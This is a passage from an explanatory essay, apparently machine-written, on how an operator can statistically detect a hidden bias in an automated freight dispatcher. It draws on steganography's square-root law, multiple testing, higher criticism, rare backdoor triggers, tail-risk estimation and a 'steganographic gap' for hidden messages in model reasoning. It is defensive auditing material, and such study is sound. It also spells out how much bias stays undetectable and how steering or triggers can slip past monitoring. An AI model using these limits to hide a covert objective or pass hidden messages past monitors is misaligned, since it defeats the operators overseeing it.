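| Loads | Smallest detectable lean | Loads moved to A |
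|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.6 points | 165 |
| 1 million | 0.16 points | 1,650 |
| 100 million | 0.016 points | 16,500 |

The larger network from the sampling example handles a million loads in about two years. At €500 each, 1,650 of those loads bring A about €825,000.

The same square root appears in research on *steganography*, the hiding of messages in ordinary-looking objects such as photographs. *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) gives a simple version in which a picture has $n$ independent pixels, each either 0 or 1, and a hidden message changes the odds for $m$ of them. If $m$ grows faster than $\sqrt{n}$, a detector can approach perfect accuracy as $n$ grows. If $m$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$, every detector ends up close to guessing. The dispatcher's problem is the same, with loads in place of pixels and a 1 for each load that goes to A.

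*Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) proved a similar law for radio. A sender who wants to stay hidden can transmit a number of bits proportional to $\sqrt{n}$ in $n$ uses of a noisy channel. *Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015) explains that the total noise over $n$ uses varies by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, so the sender's added power must stay within that variation. Researchers have since extended the law to many other channels, including quantum ones, according to *First- and Second-Order Bounds for Covert Communication Over AWGN Channels* (2023).

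The 2012 proof uses a stricter standard of secrecy than the table above. It adds the false alarm rate to the chance of a miss, a sum that equals 100% for an operator who guesses without using the data. To keep that sum above 95% at every threshold the operator could choose, the dispatcher could move only about 60 loads in a million. If the dispatcher moves between 60 and 1,650 loads in a million, the operator has some chance of noticing but can't count on it.

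These laws limit what anyone could hide, but a real dispatcher with a crude bias may exceed the limit in the first week. The laws also have an exception, which is that the hidden amount can grow in proportion to $n$ if the altered objects match the ordinary ones exactly. According to *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, this is unlikely for complex media because nobody knows their statistics perfectly. The dispatcher can't give A extra loads without changing A's share, but it could keep the share at exactly half and give A the best-paid loads. The operator should therefore add up revenue as well as loads.

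Companies can detect a smaller total bias by combining their records. Suppose 100 companies rent the same dispatcher and each handles a million loads. If each company tests only its own records, A can gain about 1,650 loads undetected at each, or 165,000 in all. A vendor that tested all the records together could detect a total gain of 16,500. Combining records works best if the dispatcher favors the same carrier everywhere. Ker noted in 2010 that nobody had a good general method for pooling evidence when the hider can choose how to spread the changes.

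### Searching 10,000 variables

The operator may not know what to count. A dispatcher might favor A only on refrigerated loads, or only for one customer, and an operator with no particular suspicion would have to test every such variable. Dividing the 5% false alarm rate among 10,000 tests raises $z_\alpha$ from 1.645 to 4.42, and the data needed grow by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{4.42+1.645}{1.645+1.645}\right)^2 \approx 3.4$$

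A one-point lean then takes about 92,000 loads to detect instead of 27,000.

Correcting for multiple tests requires surprisingly little extra data, and the proportional increase shrinks as the number of tests grows. Lazzeroni and Ray (2010), in *The cost of large numbers of hypothesis tests on power*, calculated this increase for genetic studies, which may test millions of variants. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect, ten tests need 70% more data than one, but ten million need only 13% more than one million. The tails of the bell curve thin out so quickly that a small increase in the threshold eliminates most of the extra false alarms. The correction is also stricter than necessary when variables overlap, as a load's weight and its price probably do. *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS*, also about genetic studies, describes replacing the number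 of tests with an estimate of how many are effectively independent.

Testing many groups of loads separately can take less data than testing only A's overall share. Suppose the dispatcher gives A 60% of the refrigerated loads booked on Fridays, which make up 1% of all loads, and half of the rest. A's overall share rises by 0.1 percentage points, which takes 2.7 million loads to detect. An operator who tests 10,000 groups, including this one, needs about 920 loads in this group, or 92,000 in total.

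The amount of data needed to test combinations of variables is also manageable. If the operator records 50 yes-or-no facts about each load, there are about 68 million ways to pick five facts and specify an answer to each. Each combination describes about one load in 32 if the facts are independent and each is true of half the loads. Finding a 10-point lean in one of these groups, after correcting for all 68 million tests, would take about 47,000 loads.

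Collecting more data will not reveal a bias if the auditor never tests the variable it depends on. An auditor who tested only the ordinary features in the file would not have found the lending model's secret rule, even with a million more applications.

The operator also has to choose the tests before looking at the results. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* explains that under the standard method, analysts first fix the test, the effect size and the false alarm rate, then calculate how much data they need. An operator who tries 10,000 harmless variables at a 5% false alarm rate will get about 500 alarms. If each variable picks out a group of 27,000 loads, the most lopsided group will typically show a lean of about 1.2 points by chance, which would look like a clear finding if the operator reported it alone.

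Searching many variables can turn up one that looks biased by chance. To guard against this, an auditor can search one batch of loads, record the most suspicious variable and the direction of its apparent bias, and test only that variable on new loads. The second test needs no correction for the search because the new loads weren't used to choose the variable. Rerunning an ordinary test every evening and stopping at the first alarm also makes a false alarm more likely. Cumulative-sum tests avoid this problem because their alarm limit allows for repeated checks.

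### A few steered routes among thousands

Steering can also be too weak to show on any one route and too rare to show in the total. Suppose a network has 10,000 routes with 100 loads each, and the dispatcher gives A 62.5% of the loads on 40 of these routes and half on the rest. A gains 500 loads out of a million, which is only one standard deviation of its overall count.

| Test | Chance of detection |
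|---|---|
| Count all the loads together | 26% |
| Test each route, corrected for 10,000 tests | 67% |
| Count the routes with unusually high shares | 87% |

For the last row, the operator counts the routes where A's share is more than 3.3 standard deviations above half. About five routes would exceed that threshold by chance, and the steering raises the number to about 13. An alarm set at ten routes has a false alarm rate of about 3%. If it went off, the operator would have good evidence that the dispatcher favors A on some routes, but about five of the 13 would be there by chance, and the operator couldn't tell which ones from the count.

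Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, developed a general version of this test from a story told by the statistician John Tukey. A young psychologist is proud that 11 of 250 tests were significant at the 5% level, until a senior researcher points out that chance alone should have produced 12.5. *Higher criticism* compares the number of significant results with the number expected by chance. Donoho and Jin do this at every threshold in a range and use the largest discrepancy, so the operator doesn't need to know in advance that 3.3 is a good cutoff. (The 87% assumes a cutoff chosen in advance, and trying them all would lower it a little.)

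They also described how strong a rare effect has to be before any test can find it. Write the share of affected routes as $n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is now the number of routes and a larger $\beta$ means that fewer are affected. Measured in standard deviations of one route's noise, the effect on each affected route has to exceed

$$\mu^* = \sqrt{2\rho\ln n}, \qquad \rho = \begin{cases} \beta-\tfrac{1}{2} & \text{if } \tfrac{1}{2}<\beta\le\tfrac{3}{4} \\ \left(1-\sqrt{1-\beta}\right)^2 & \text{if } \tfrac{3}{4}<\beta<1 \end{cases}$$

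This is the *detection boundary*. Above it, higher criticism becomes almost certain to give the right answer as the number of routes grows, even if nobody knows how many routes are affected or how strongly. Below it, every test becomes no better than guessing. For 40 affected routes in 10,000, $\beta$ is 0.6 and the boundary is 1.36 standard deviations, or a lean of about 7 points on each affected route. For ten affected routes in 10,000, the boundary is a lean of about 11 points.

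With only 10,000 routes, however, the boundary is too low. A 7-point lean on 40 routes would add three or four routes to the 34 or so that would be more than 2.7 standard deviations above half by chance, which is too small an increase to notice. Even the best test in the table misses the example's 12.5-point lean 13% of the time, although that lean is nearly twice the boundary.

The method also depends on knowing how much the scores should vary by chance. Donoho and Jin's *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) applies it to 3,571 genes in patients with two types of leukemia. Under the theoretical noise model, the probability of getting a score as high as the observed one by chance was about 0.005%. When Donoho and Jin shuffled the real data to measure the noise directly, the probability was about 1%. Freight routes would probably have the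 same problem. B may be short of trucks in some towns and A in others, so their shares would vary more than coin tosses do even without steering.

### Triggers too rare for random tests

A dispatcher could also behave normally except when a load has some rare feature, known as a trigger. If the trigger occurs in a share $q$ of inputs, the operator needs about $3/q$ random tests for a 95% chance that at least one contains it, as in discovery sampling.

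A million tests will miss a trigger that occurs once in a million inputs 37% of the time, and one that occurs once in ten million inputs 90% of the time. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Finding a one-in-a-billion event by random testing would take about three billion runs.

A freight operator might reasonably ignore a trigger that occurs only by chance, once in a billion loads. The larger network handles 480,000 loads a year and would encounter it about once in 2,000 years. But a trigger this rare is a serious problem if someone can supply it deliberately, for example by typing a particular phrase into a booking form. How often the phrase appears in ordinary bookings then doesn't predict how often the dispatcher will encounter it.

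*Tail risk estimation* tries to calculate the probability of a rare failure without finding an example. In an illustration from Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a detector flags an AI system's action as catastrophic only if 20 measurements of it are all too high at once. Suppose the analyst finds a feature inside the model that drives each measurement, and each feature is active in one case in 100. Ordinary tests can establish all 20 of those rates. If the features are independent, the chance that all are active together is

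$$\left(\frac{1}{100}\right)^{20} = 10^{-40}$$

This estimate depends mostly on the assumption that the features activate independently. If one trigger activates all 20 features, the true probability could be as high as one in 100. An analyst would have to understand the model well enough to rule out such a trigger. The center is optimistic about the approach but reports that it had not outperformed methods based on *importance sampling* in experiments.

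In importance sampling, the operator tests suspicious inputs more often than they occur in normal use, then corrects the results for this. If the operator makes a one-in-a-million trigger 1,000 times more common in the tests, about 3,000 tests will probably include it at least once. The operator then counts each hit as a thousandth of a hit. The operator still has to guess which kinds of input to make more common.

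Other methods build up to the rare event in stages. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* breaks a small probability into a product of larger ones. A one-in-a-million event might consist of six steps that each happen one time in ten, and a few hundred samples can measure each step. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) lets a model write part of its answer, uses the model's internal activity to judge which partial answers are most likely to end in the event, and draws more of the remaining samples from those. On safety-related tasks, this was more efficient and reliable than plain sampling.

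Staged methods need a sign that the model is getting closer to the event. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that a perfect sign would already contain the answer, and that training a program to recognize such a sign is hard because ordinary runs contain few examples. A trigger that has no effect until the whole phrase is present might give no sign.

The operator also has to define the event precisely enough for ordinary software to check it. Software can check "paid A at least €500 more than B's quote for the same service", but not "gave A a near-tie for the wrong reason".

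### Baselines that move

Unless the carriers are identical, the operator has to estimate what A's share would have been without steering, and errors in that estimate don't shrink as loads accumulate. If the estimate is typically off by $\tau$, the smallest detectable lean is

$$\delta = 3.29\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}+\tau^2}$$

Suppose $\tau$ is one percentage point. The smallest detectable lean is about 3.5 points after 15,000 loads and 3.3 points after a million, and counting more loads doesn't lower it further. This limit comes from systematic error, as in plutonium accounting. The square-root law no longer limits A's hidden gain, which can reach about 33,000 loads in a million and 3.3 million in 100 million. Bash and colleagues describe the same effect in radio, where a sender can hide a message whose length grows in proportion to $n$ if the noise level fluctuates. This works even if the listener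 knows the range of the fluctuations, because there is no constant baseline for comparison.

Software updates move the baseline abruptly. If the vendor updates the dispatcher every six weeks, each version handles about 21,000 loads at 500 a day. Even with a perfect baseline, the operator could detect only leans above about 1.1 points within one version. Each update may also change an innocent bias, as when Google's official release of Gemini 2.5 Flash switched to preferring the top row of products. If the innocent biases of successive versions are unrelated, they partly cancel over time, while the lean from a hidden objective that survives the updates remains. With innocent biases of about one point, the operator could detect a persistent lean of about 1.2 points after nine versions, or about a year.

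Seasonal effects repeat too slowly to average out. An operator who compares each December with earlier ones has only ten comparisons after a decade, and the carriers' fleets will have changed by then. High demand can also raise A's share without any steering. If B has fewer trucks and runs out first in busy weeks, A gets a larger share of the loads, perhaps in the same weeks when extra loads are worth most to A.

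Giving a random 5% of loads to simple software, as suggested for the balance in euros, also removes the effects of seasons and demand, because both groups of loads face them equally. If the software settles ties by coin toss, comparing A's share in the two groups over a million loads can detect a lean of about 0.75 points. A perfectly known baseline would allow detection down to 0.16 points, but the comparison keeps improving as loads accumulate. Dividing the loads equally between the groups would lower the detectable lean to about 0.33 points. The comparison can't remove the effects of the dispatcher's innocent faults, such as a preference for the first name on a list, so the operator still needs paired tests.

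### Limits on computation

Cryptographers have proved that someone who trains a model can plant behavior that no efficient test of inputs and outputs will find, assuming that secure digital signatures are possible. The planted behavior appears only on inputs that a tester can't feasibly find. The result doesn't apply to a dispatcher that favors A in its everyday decisions, because a tester can count those decisions.

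The Alignment Research Center argues that estimates of the probability of a catastrophic action might be useful even if accurate ones are too hard to compute. An auditor would need only enough evidence that the model would take such an action deliberately under some conditions. The center expects the probability to be much higher for systems with a harmful hidden aim than for harmless systems, which would take such actions only by accident.

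### Measuring a hidden signal by its effect

A hidden message may leave no statistical trace in the text that carries it, but it is useful only if someone acts on it. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes measuring how much the message changes decisions. Older methods compare a suspect text with ordinary text. This is circular for the written reasoning of language models, because collecting ordinary examples requires already knowing which texts contain hidden messages.

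Their method compares a *receiver*, which may know how to decode the message, with a *sentinel*, a trusted system of similar ability that doesn't. Each does a task with and without the message. Write $I$ for the improvement that the message brings. The *steganographic gap* is

$$\Delta = I_{\text{receiver}} - I_{\text{sentinel}}$$

Suppose carriers submit sealed quotes, and the operator suspects that the dispatcher's routine messages to A's bidding software reveal what B has quoted. The operator replaces the messages with a standard text on randomly chosen loads. A's software undercuts B by less than €10 on 20% of loads with the standard text and 32% with the original messages. For a trusted model given the same bidding task, the rate rises only from 20% to 21%. The first increase is 11 points larger than the second, so the messages contain something that A's software can use and the trusted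 model can't.

Anwar and colleagues found in controlled experiments that the gap changed systematically with the strength of the encoding and the monitor's ability. But the comparison is only as reliable as the sentinel. If A's software is better at bidding than the sentinel, it may get more out of an innocent message about traffic or fuel prices, which would make the gap positive even though the message contains no code.

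The operator also has to choose a task on which the hidden message would help. If the messages revealed B's late deliveries instead of its quotes, a test of undercutting might show nothing. Small gaps also take many bids to measure, because the operator has to estimate four success rates. With the usual error rates, an 11-point gap takes about 2,500 bids in total, and a one-point gap takes about 280,000.
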